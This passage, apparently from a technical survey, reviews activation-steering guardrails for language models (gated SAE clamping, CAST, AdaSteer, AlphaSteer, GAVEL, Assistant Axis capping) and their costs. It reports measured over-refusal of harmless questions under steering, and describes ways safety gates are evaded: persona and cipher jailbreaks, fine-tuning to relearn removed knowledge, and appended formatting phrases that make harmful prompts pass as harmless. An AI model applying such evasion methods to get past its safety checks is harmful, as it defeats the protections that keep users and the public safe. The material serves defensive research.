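The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of ρ over the retain set, so DSG acts on about 5% of the retain texts. If ρ(x) is above τ, DSG sets every selected feature to −c on every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive. Otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose τ is 0.2. A 50-token question with 15 activated tokens has ρ = 0.3, so DSG clamps all 20 selected features on all 50 tokens. With five activated tokens, ρ is 0.1 and the model runs normally.

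Muhamed and colleagues prove that no other gate with the same false-alarm rate would catch more hazardous inputs than this one, provided that ρ contains all the available evidence and a higher ρ never makes an input less likely to be hazardous. This is a strong assumption, because two inputs with the same ρ would have to be equally likely to be hazardous, whichever features fired and wherever they fired.

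They also work out that, to have no drawback compared with clamping single tokens, a gate must exclude some harmless inputs that would have set off a feature, and no hazardous ones. The gate does not act on hazardous inputs whose ρ is above zero but below τ. A short dangerous question at the end of a long harmless document could be such a case, because the document lowers ρ.

### How well the gate worked

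Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with c = 500. They used Farrell and colleagues' hazardous-biology questions and the same filter, keeping the 522 of 1,273 that the model reliably answered correctly. The same filter left 305 general-knowledge questions. The unmodified model therefore scores 100% on both sets, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Hazardous cybersecurity |
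|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DSG | 29.64 | 99.34 | 26.74 |
| RMU (retraining) | 50.00 | 99.47 | 88.00 |
| Static clamping | 59.22 | 99.03 | 52.73 |

The general-knowledge scores are for the biology settings. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves about 6% of the model's measured biology knowledge under DSG, 33% under RMU and 46% under static clamping. The filter removes lucky guesses but also everything the model knows only partly, so the scores describe the questions the model could answer most reliably. For each method, the team reported the setting that scored lowest on the hazardous questions while keeping at least 99% of general knowledge. This treats the methods alike, though all of them might do slightly worse on new questions.

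The general-knowledge questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Most of these subjects are far from dangerous biology, so a gate should easily tell them apart from it. For a harder test, Muhamed and colleagues trained a model on BBC news articles, then tried to block what it had learned from some of them while preserving what it had learned from others. DSG reduced knowledge of the blocked articles by 98.5% and of the others by 4.2%. It reduced word-for-word recall less, by 44%. The team lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile for this test.

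Further experiments tested the gate and the features separately. With the same features but no gate, clamp strengths above 100 removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered general knowledge. The choice of features also helped. At equal strength and without a gate, hazardous-biology scores were 8% lower on average with DSG's features than with Farrell and colleagues' features. Setting the threshold above the 95th percentile let more hazardous questions through, and setting it below the 90th caused more side effects.

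The threshold is harder to set without example texts. In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching their labels for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity". The guardrail still beat RMU and static clamping, but the best threshold was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. They found these values by comparing results across many thresholds, which a builder without test data could not do.

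They also tested relearning, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model on hazardous material to bring the knowledge back. The assumed attacker works through a company's interface and cannot edit the weights directly. The team fine-tuned for ten passes on the biology test questions themselves. RMU's protection collapsed quickly, and the model ended up more accurate than an ordinary model given the same fine-tuning. With DSG added on top of RMU, accuracy stayed near 25% throughout. With DSG on the ordinary model, accuracy rose slowly. When DSG was also active during the fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance until about the seventh pass, but the model lost some general knowledge. These results depend on the provider keeping control of the guardrail.

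### Using some features to trigger another

A guardrail can monitor one group of features and change a different one. The Refusal Clamp, from *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* by Matthew Khoriaty and colleagues, monitors ten features associated with hazardous biology. When any of them rises above 0.05, the guardrail takes a single feature labelled as related to refusal and sets it to −500. One feature on one token can therefore trigger the guardrail, which doesn't test the input as a whole.

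On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 57.1% to 53.5%, a loss of about 11% of the model's score above chance. RMU reduced hazardous accuracy less, to 31.5%, but did not reduce general knowledge accuracy. These figures are not comparable with DSG's because Khoriaty and colleagues used all 1,273 hazardous questions and a version of the model without chat training.

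Pushing a refusal feature down is an odd way to block an answer, since it should make refusal less likely. The model also had no chat training to teach it to refuse. The clamp seems to disrupt the model instead, and the one adversarial test supports this. The researchers searched for a string of 32 tokens that would make the model give a target answer when added to a question. They tried one question and ran the search for 200 rounds. The attack got the unprotected model to produce text about *E. coli* and viral RNA, but with either the Refusal Clamp or RMU in place, the model produced gibberish.

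Khoriaty and colleagues give this result little weight. They suspect they failed to break RMU because their attack was too weak, since other researchers have broken established unlearning methods with enough computing power. They call for longer searches, more questions and other kinds of attack. They also point out that anyone with the model's weights can remove the clamp.

### Gates made from directions

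A gate doesn't need an SAE. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two directions in the ordinary activations. The condition vector c detects a type of prompt, and the behaviour vector v produces refusal. The method, known as CAST, changes the activation h to

h′ = h + αv if s(h, c) > θ

and otherwise leaves it alone. Here α is a fixed strength, θ is the threshold, and s is a similarity based on the angle between h and c.

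To build a gate for harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues extracted a vector by comparing 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with everyday instructions. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. The same search determined whether the gate should open above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the best gate opened when a prompt's similarity to the vector was below 0.048. Harmful prompts therefore don't have to score high on the vector for it to separate them from everyday instructions.

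With this gate, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. But the harmful prompts were not jailbreaks, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. A builder can also combine gates, for example to refuse any prompt about hate speech or legal advice. Reversing a gate can make a health assistant refuse everything except health questions.

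CAST makes one yes-or-no decision about whether to steer the model. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the standard implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so it can't react if the reply becomes harmful later. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that in tests on toxic language, CAST often failed to trigger in Gemma 2 2B, so toxicity fell only a little. Stronger steering wouldn't change the replies to inputs that don't trigger it.

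### Varying the strength

An alternative is to give each input a push of a different size. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, add two vectors:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ_c v_c

The first vector pushes towards refusal and the second towards answering. AdaSteer sets the first vector's strength, λᵣ, using the direction that separates refused requests from answered ones. Along this direction, it measures how far the input's activation lies from the average for harmful requests that the model answered. The further the activation lies from refusal, the larger λᵣ becomes. This alone would make the model refuse some harmless questions, because they also lie far from refusal. AdaSteer therefore sets the second vector's strength, λ_c, by measuring the activation along a direction that separates harmless requests from harmful ones that the model answered. The more harmless an input looks, the larger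 λ_c becomes. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to examples to relate each strength to its measurement.

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer against seven existing jailbreak methods. The average share of attacks that failed rose from 41% to 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 30% to 86% on Gemma 2 9B. With CAST, the averages were 42% and 34%. On questions that only sound dangerous, AdaSteer lowered the share that Qwen answered from 95% to 91% but raised Gemma's from 86% to 93%. CAST stopped none of the attacks that hide the request in a cipher on any of the three models tested, while AdaSteer stopped 75% to 88% of them. Perhaps CAST's gate did not detect requests in cipher because it was built from plainly worded ones. Zhao and colleagues adjusted AdaSteer on a small set of jailbreaks kept separate from the test data, and none of the seven methods was designed to defeat it.

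Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the threshold with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues choose a matrix Δ so that the push it adds to an activation h, Δh, is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. This is possible if the activations of harmless prompts are almost zero along some directions. For example, suppose activations have three coordinates and the third is always zero for harmless prompts. A matrix that uses only the third coordinate then gives no push to harmless prompts, but does push malicious prompts whose third coordinate is non-zero. Sheng and colleagues find such directions from a sample of harmless prompts, restrict Δ to them, and fit Δ by least squares within that restriction. The push is guaranteed to be close to zero only for harmless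 prompts whose activations resemble the sample.

In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues use two gates together to control a set of safety directions. They also train the SAE so that each feature's direction is encouraged to give similar weights to neurons that tend to be active together. On Llama 3 8B, this training change raised their measure of selective refusal by 20.1 points on one jailbreak benchmark and 16.8 on another. Both versions used the same gates, so the gain came from better directions.

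### Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones

Everyday instructions are an easy test for a gate. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests per model, all of which that model had answered, and had another language model write 29 variations on each. Nineteen kept the harmful meaning but changed the wording, spelling or language. Five kept the form of the request but made the content harmless, and five used its alarming words in a harmless question. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts answered.

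| Method | When it acts | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Never | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Plain steering | Always, at fixed strength | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | When the gate opens | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | Always, at varying strength | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
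| AlphaSteer | Always, through the matrix | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

On every model, all three selective methods preserved more harmless answers than plain steering did. Models refused the fewest harmful prompts under CAST, which is consistent with its gate sometimes staying closed. On Llama, even the best method left more than a quarter of the harmless questions unanswered.

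The methods also made different kinds of mistakes. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless questions that had the same form as a harmful one, while on Gemma, CAST was more sensitive to alarming words. A test of general knowledge can miss such errors. CAST lowered Llama's score on such a test by only 0.07 points, although the share of harmless variations the model answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer's matrix, which is meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected, lowered scores on the same test by about 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma.

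### Writing rules for the gate

A single direction or share has to cover everything harmful. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead detects smaller components, called cognitive elements, and combines them with logical rules, much as security software does to recognise attacks on a computer network. The 23 elements in the study include making a threat, building trust, discussing tax and telling someone to click on something.

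For each element, they had a language model write several hundred short examples and recorded the activations of the model they wanted to protect as it revised them. They used these recordings to train a small neural network that estimates, as the protected model runs, which elements are present. A person then writes the rules. The rule for phishing, for instance, is

creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking them to provide something OR personal information)

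The elements of a rule may appear at different points in a conversation. When they satisfy the rule, the system can stop the model, replace its reply or steer its activations. Developers can see which rule the system acted on and which tokens triggered it. They can add a rule without retraining if its elements already exist.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including scams and racist content. On Mistral 7B, GAVEL wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects, whereas CAST flagged 60% on average. GAVEL added under 1% to the running time. When harmless chatter diluted the harmful content, a GPT-4 judge reading the text caught only 12% of conversations that encouraged delusions, but GAVEL caught at least 85% in every category. Rules built from English examples also worked in Spanish and Mandarin.

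GPT-4.1 generated both the examples and the test conversations, which may have made the task easier. GAVEL did worse on some ordinary conversations from other sources, raising false alarms on 8.8% of one collection and 0.8% of another. The experiments measured only detection, so they don't show how well steering would work after a rule fires. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could get harmful help without activating the elements in a rule.

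### When harmful requests are rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that a gate catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the gate catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the gate flags 4,995 of them.

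The guardrail acts 5,090 times, and only 95 of those interventions, about 2%, fall on harmful requests. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the gate catches, and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of interventions on harmful requests = pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

These numbers are invented, but DSG does set its threshold to target a false-alarm rate of 5% on texts like those in its retain set. GAVEL's two false-alarm rates for ordinary conversations are 8.8% and 0.8%. If the gate still catches 95% of harmful requests, about 1% of interventions would fall on harmful requests at the 8.8% rate, and about 11% at the 0.8% rate.

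The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the interventions to fall on harmful requests. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of data. At that rate, a test on 1,000 harmless conversations, the number Rozenfeld and colleagues used, would produce only about one false alarm. A stricter threshold lowers the rate but also lets more harmful requests through.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the guardrail does when it acts. Most harmless users may not notice a mild push towards refusal, but setting 20 features to −500 could give almost 5% of harmless users a wrong or garbled answer. The share of false alarms also depends on how common harmful requests are. In a service where one request in ten is harmful, 68% of the same gate's interventions would be on harmful requests.

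### Errors the guardrail inherits from its gate

A gate is a detector, so its errors become the guardrail's errors. If the gate misses a harmful request, the guardrail does nothing, however well it would have suppressed the answer. Research on detectors is therefore also evidence about gates, even when the researchers weren't studying guardrails.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, reports preliminary work at Anthropic on classifiers that distinguish harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. Some classifiers used SAE features as input and others used the ordinary activations. With the feature-based classifiers, the researchers could see which features counted towards each verdict. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about formatting an academic paper. Such instructions have no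 bearing on whether a request is dangerous, but most prompts that contained them in the machine-written training data were harmless.

The researchers added each of three short formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had correctly identified. Both kinds of classifier rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The classifiers that read ordinary activations failed too because the flaw was in the training data. For comparison, the researchers looked for weaknesses directly in the ordinary activations and found phrases thanking the reader for help, but adding these changed few verdicts. Features therefore helped them find the flaw and could help a builder check a gate, though an attacker with white-box access could use them in the same way. The flaw was harder to fix. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, it did worse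 on most of the test sets.

Features did have an advantage on prompts in other languages and encodings, where the feature-based classifier scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for ordinary activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In another experiment, using only the reconstruction error worked about as well as using the features, so a gate based only on features omits useful evidence.

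A gate also has to combine readings from many tokens into one decision. DSG uses the share of tokens that activate a feature. Bricken and colleagues compared using each feature's highest activity in the prompt with using its activity on the last token. The highest value worked better on machine-written prompts but worse on prompts written by people. They weren't sure why but suspected that the highest value made it easier for the classifier to learn quirks of the machine-written data.

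Ordinary typos can weaken a guardrail that reads a single token, even when no one is trying to evade it. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites a figure that more than 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. The study tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. With the probe set to allow 1% false alarms, adding about three common typos to each message reduced the share of attacks it detected by 12 percentage points, although the model's replies stayed essentially the same.

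A typo turns the activation direction that the probe reads by 43 to 56 degrees at the token where it occurs. The disturbance falls below 15% within about ten tokens. Adjusting the threshold did not restore the lost detections, and training the probe on messages with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message, for the probe only, and reading the activation there, where the disturbance had faded, reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

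Combining readings from several tokens also limited the loss to at most 0.5 points when the typos were close together. When they were spread through the message, even the combining methods that David and colleagues tried lost about 3.8 points. A gate like DSG's, which counts tokens across the whole input, should therefore work well with one misspelled word but may miss some harmful requests from a user who types carelessly throughout.

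## Changing the activations

When a guardrail acts, it replaces the activation h with an altered one, h′, before h reaches the next layer. Methods for computing h′ differ in how much they change h and which tokens they affect.

A three-dimensional example shows the differences. Suppose an SAE has two features, one for weapons with direction d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and one for refusal with direction d₂ = (0, 1, 0). It has no feature for the third dimension, so anything there is reconstruction error. Token A, from an answer about weapons, has activation (4, 0.5, 1), so the weapons feature is at 4, the refusal feature is at 0.5, and the error e is (0, 0, 1). Token B, from a reply in which the model is already refusing, has activation (0, 3, 1).

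### Five operations

A guardrail built on an SAE encodes h into feature activities z, changes some of them to get z′, decodes the result and usually adds the reconstruction error back:

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e

The original activation equals W_dec z + b_dec + e, so the difference between the two is

h′ − h = Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

The guardrail therefore adds some multiple of each changed feature's direction, and the operations differ only in the size of that multiple.

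Setting feature i to zero removes what the feature was contributing and nothing more:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

If the feature isn't firing, nothing changes. This is often too gentle: Farrell and colleagues had to push their natural-selection feature to about −20 before the model's answer changed. Clamping the feature to a negative value, −c, pushes past zero in the opposite direction:

h′ = h − (zᵢ + c)dᵢ

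The push is at least c, even where the feature was silent, unless the guardrail skips those tokens as Farrell and colleagues' did.

To raise a refusal feature r to a value k, the guardrail adds

h′ = h + (k − zᵣ)dᵣ

O'Brien and colleagues used k = 12. The clamp raises the refusal feature most when the feature is inactive. If the feature is already above k, the clamp lowers it. A builder can avoid this by clamping only when zᵣ is below k.

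The mean shift that Assogba and colleagues use in CC-Delta moves every selected feature by a fixed amount:

h′ = h + α Σᵢ Δᵢdᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the average difference in feature i between the plain and jailbroken requests, and α is the strength. The formula doesn't include the current activity zᵢ.

Capping needs no SAE, only a direction v of length 1 and a limit τ:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

The projection ⟨h,v⟩ measures how far h extends along v. If the projection is 0.5 and τ = 2, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v and raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. Replacing min with max makes τ a ceiling instead of a floor, which would suit a harmful direction. For example, a ceiling of 1 on the weapons direction would lower token A's first coordinate from 4 to 1.

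The table shows the result of applying each operation to both tokens. The mean shift is −3 for the weapons feature and +2 for the refusal feature, with α = 1. Capping uses the refusal direction as v.

| Operation | Token A: (4, 0.5, 1) | Token B: (0, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons feature set to 0 | (0, 0.5, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Weapons feature clamped to −20 on every token | (−20, 0.5, 1) | (−20, 3, 1) |
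| Refusal feature raised to 12 | (4, 12, 1) | (0, 12, 1) |
| Mean shift | (1, 2.5, 1) | (−3, 5, 1) |
| Capping with τ = 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |

Zeroing and capping don't change token B, even without a gate. The other three operations do, even though the model was already declining. Both capping and raising the refusal feature leave the weapons feature at 4 on token A, so they work only if the push towards refusal is stronger than the weapons feature's effect.

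### Keeping or discarding the reconstruction error

All the SAE results in the table keep the third coordinate at 1 because the guardrail adds e back. The alternative is to pass on only what the SAE can represent:

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec

If the guardrail discards the error e and sets the weapons feature to zero, token A becomes (0, 0.5, 0). Token B also changes, to (0, 3, 0), even though it had no weapons feature to suppress. Discarding the error alters every token that passes through the SAE, and in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs the error could hold up to 35% of the variance. Any grammar, facts or instructions that the dictionary missed would be lost, so a guardrail meant for ordinary use normally keeps e.

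The error can carry harmful information past the guardrail, which is the argument for discarding it. If only named features reach the later layers, the guardrail could inspect or suppress everything in the activation at that point. A compromise would be to discard the error only when a gate has flagged the input, which would confine the damage to flagged requests, including false alarms.

A programmer who keeps the reconstruction error e has to compute it before changing the features. If e is computed from the edited reconstruction instead, adding it back cancels the edit and returns h exactly.

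CC-Delta also doesn't intervene on the special tokens that chat models use to mark the start of a text or a change of speaker. Assogba and colleagues exclude these tokens because the SAEs' training data generally contained nothing like them.

### What a guardrail can compute in advance

The builder knows every number in the mean shift before the model runs. In the example, the shift adds (−3, 2, 0) to every token. Even with thousands of features, it is still one fixed vector, which the builder can compute once and store. The builder therefore needs the SAE only to choose the features.

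This works because the decoder only multiplies and adds, and because the guardrail keeps the error. Assogba and colleagues compared the two methods at nearly 16,000 token positions per model, and the results differed on average by less than one part in five million. Adding the stored vector took 0.07 to 0.08 milliseconds per token, while running the SAE took 0.9 to 2.2, which is 13 to 29 times as long. These times cover only the steering step. If everything else in a model took 20 milliseconds per token, an SAE step of 2 milliseconds would slow it down by about 10%.

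Adding a fixed vector can't replace a clamp, because the change a clamp makes depends on the feature's current activity. Setting the weapons feature to zero adds −4d₁ to token A, where its activity is 4, and nothing to token B, where it is already zero. Capping also depends on the current projection, and whether a gate opens depends on some measurement.

Reading a few features is much cheaper than running the whole SAE, however. The activity of one feature is

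zᵢ = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is that feature's row of the encoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, and the SAE in CC-Delta has about 131,000 features. Encoding all of them takes more than 500 million multiplications per token, while encoding one takes 4,096. As long as the guardrail adds the error back, the clamp formulas need only the chosen features' activities and directions. An SAE that keeps only the k largest activities is an exception, because it has to compute all of them to find out which are the largest. Discarding the error also rules out the shortcut, since the guardrail then needs the full reconstruction.

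In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use this shortcut to detect harmful answers. One of their detectors reads 15 of the 163,840 features in a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. The system kept at least 96% of its normal throughput (tokens produced per second) with each detector they tested. It refuses flagged requests instead of steering them, so this figure applies to reading activations, not changing them.

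*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that steering with fixed vectors adds negligible time on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The paper's own method computes a new steering adjustment for each token and slows generation.

### Running a guardrail in serving software

A company that serves a model to many users runs many conversations at once. To do this it uses software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, which gains speed in ways that make activations hard to reach. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) say in *vLLM Hook v1* that the standard version of vLLM provides no way to read or change the important internal states. Their plug-in makes both possible, with what they describe as a small slowdown.

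One obstacle is that the software processes tokens from many requests together in a batch and admits a new request as soon as another finishes, so a request's position in the batch keeps changing. A guardrail that records its gate as open for row 7 could soon be steering another user's conversation. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a version that didn't keep separate records for each request released 878 answers that would otherwise have been refused under the same rules.

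The other obstacle is that the software records the sequence of operations on the graphics processor (GPU) and replays it for each token. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the main processor takes no part in the replay, so an ordinary "if the feature is above 5, then clamp it" in the code between two layers never runs. The test has to be part of the recorded sequence. For the conditional steering method of Lee and colleagues, OrigaMI computes the condition at layer 12 and stores the result in the GPU's memory. The steering operations at layers 15 to 23 always run, and the stored result determines whether they add the refusal vector.

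A full SAE also takes up GPU memory that could hold users' conversations, which limits how many requests the system can handle at once. Blum and colleagues free this memory for conversations whenever the SAE is switched off.

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how much steering with fixed vectors reduces throughput in vLLM. They steered a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, using vectors of zeros so that the answers stayed the same length. The table shows the loss of throughput, calculated from their measurements.

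| Steering | Many requests, short answers | Many requests, long answers | One request, short answer | One request, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| One vector, all layers | 12.3% | 6.5% | 21.3% | 16.2% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 18.9% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 23.0% |

Short answers had at most 128 tokens and long ones at most 2,048. In batches, most of the loss of speed comes with the first steered layer, which suggests that the extra machinery takes more time than the additions. The percentage lost should be smaller on a larger model, which does far more work per token while the additions remain simple. Two older steering tools, which don't use vLLM, were 11 and 22 times slower than EasySteer on long answers in batches. Timing a guardrail in research software can therefore give a badly misleading idea of its speed in production.

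### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping in their January 2026 study of the Assistant Axis, the direction that measures how far a model is behaving as its usual assistant self. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters, answering 240 questions under five different instructions for each character. Another language model judged how fully each answer played the part, and the team dropped characters with too few usable answers. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers. The axis at each layer is the average for the model's ordinary answers minus the average for the characters it played fully.

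Subtracting two averages always produces a direction, even if it is meaningless, so the team also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the ordinary assistant near the evaluator end. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. The characters a model can play therefore seem to differ most in how close they are to the assistant.

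The attacks were 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks covering 44 kinds of harm. Each one is an instruction to play a character who would be likely to comply, followed by a harmful question. Without steering, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a character got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

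The team first shifted the activations at every token towards the assistant end by a fixed amount. Harmful answers became much rarer, and the models usually gave a harmless answer on the same subject instead of refusing. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the team developed capping because constant steering risks making a model less capable.

They tested capping on Qwen and Llama. To set the limit τ, they measured projections for 912,000 answers, some from the ordinary assistant and some from characters, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They combined these limits with ranges of 4, 8 or 16 adjacent layers in Qwen, and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama, at different depths. For each setting, they compared the fall in harmful answers with the change in scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

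| Model | Layers capped | Limit | Attacks that succeeded without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46 to 53, of 64 | 25th percentile | 83% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 to 71, of 80 | 25th percentile | 65% | 33% |

Lu and colleagues report that harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no loss of capability. The success rates in the table fell by about half. They come from *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article about the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also reports a fall of roughly 50%. At the table's rates, about 450 of the 1,100 attacks still worked on Qwen and about 360 on Llama. Even a 60% fall would leave success rates of about 33% on Qwen and 26% on Llama.

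Scores on the four tests held steady or rose slightly, with Qwen going from 81% to 83% in mathematics, for example. But the team chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests that they report, so fresh prompts might give somewhat worse results. Persona-based jailbreaks are also the attacks that capping should handle best, because they work by moving the model away from its assistant persona.

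Capping acts more often than its name suggests. According to Lu and colleagues, the 25th-percentile limit is close to the average projection of the model's ordinary answers. If ordinary tokens are spread evenly around that average, capping changes about half of them, though mostly by small amounts. Anthropic, by contrast, describes the method as acting only when activations drift beyond a normal range.

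The axis also measures distance from the assistant rather than harmfulness. A model playing an angel is about as far along it as a model playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. In an experiment with 2,750 opening turns, the model's position after the first turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered harmful questions in the next turn. Answers from near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, which supports keeping a model there, but a cap also pulls back harmless characters.

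Lu and colleagues also tested capping on long conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. They sent the same user messages again with capping switched on. The capped models suggested contact with other people and treated talk of suicide as a sign of serious distress. These were individual case studies, and another language model played the user in most of them.

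Coding sessions of up to 15 turns caused little drift, unlike emotional or philosophical conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in much longer coding sessions, in many of the 23 newer models it tested. A single reminder in the prompt largely restored the assistant's usual manner. A company that uses somebody else's model can also add a reminder, since doing so requires no access to activations.

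### Choosing the layers and the strength

Studies disagree about the best depth. Following earlier steering research, Assogba and colleagues tried layers around the middle of each model and settled on layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Capping worked best about 70% to 90% of the way through the model. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looked for safety features that jailbreaks switch off and found them in the last 15% to 20% of the layers in every model it tested.

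These studies changed or measured different things, so one result doesn't refute another. An early change has more layers in which to affect the answer, but those layers may also counteract it. A late change has few layers left in which to alter what the model is about to write. The practical approach is to test several depths, though public SAEs may exist for only some layers. Assogba and colleagues had an SAE for only one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. If a gate controls the change, it must also take its input from an earlier layer than the one being changed.

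Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. Capping too few layers probably fails because later layers push the activation back past the limit. Capping worked best across 8 layers in Qwen (12.5% of its layers) and 16 in Llama (20%).

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, adding the same vector at 16 layers contributes a total of 16 times that vector by the end, so a builder who widens the range of layers should lower the strength. Caps don't build up, because once the cap at one layer has raised the projection to the limit, the next cap does little unless the projection has fallen again.

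Strengths such as −20, 12 and −500 are hard to interpret on their own because activations differ in length between models and layers. When Lu and colleagues added a fixed vector, they scaled it to the average activation length at that layer.

The length also helps explain why a hard push garbles the text. On token A, the clamp to −20 increases the activation's length from 4.2 to 20. Modern models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer's computations, so the rest of token A's activation shrinks to about a fifth of its former size. The later layers then receive a very strong "not weapons" signal and only a weak signal about the sentence the model was writing.

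If the push is too weak, the model keeps answering harmful requests in fluent text, so only testing it with attacks will reveal the problem. At intermediate strengths, an attack may partly succeed. In one conversation, a Qwen model with capped activations still played the information broker that a jailbreak had told it to be, but it refused the requests for illegal information or suggested lawful alternatives.

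The effects of pushing too hard depend on the operation. Raising a refusal feature too far makes the model start to decline harmless questions. With CC-Delta, the model gets worse at following instructions roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, until its text becomes unreadable. Pushing models far in the wrong direction along the Assistant Axis made them write mystical, theatrical prose or invent a human life story, so either symptom could mean that a builder has reversed the sign of the vector.

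A builder can find a setting between these extremes by limiting the loss of utility and searching within that limit, as Assogba and colleagues did. CC-Delta has two controls, the number of features and the strength α. Raising either one generally makes the model gradually safer and less useful, so an automatic search can find a good combination. Dense steering has only one control, the strength, and its effects on Llama changed abruptly.

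The final test should use the software that will serve the model. Lu and colleagues found that scores were consistently 2% to 3% worse in vLLM, which is used to serve models, than in Transformers, a common research library. A loss of that size could be much of what a builder had been willing to accept from the guardrail itself.

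## Measuring the damage to ordinary use

A limit on lost utility protects only the abilities that the builder measures. Many studies of guardrails measure utility mainly with a test of general knowledge. Scores on such a test barely reflected the harmless questions that Llama refused under CAST, and the test can also miss long answers that become incoherent halfway through.

### What to measure

Knowledge and reasoning are the easiest to test. MMLU, the usual knowledge test, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K tests reasoning with school mathematics problems, for which the model writes out its working. Instruction following needs a separate test, because a model can stop doing what users ask without losing its knowledge.

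Fluency also needs its own check, partly because a model that writes only gibberish looks safe, as it did under CC-Delta's strongest settings. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated judges can count repeated words or punctuation as successful steering. Steering can also make text worse while leaving it fluent. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) used a language model and a human annotator as judges and found that steering unintentionally changed 15 qualities of text. Steered answers were more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more and offered less evidence.

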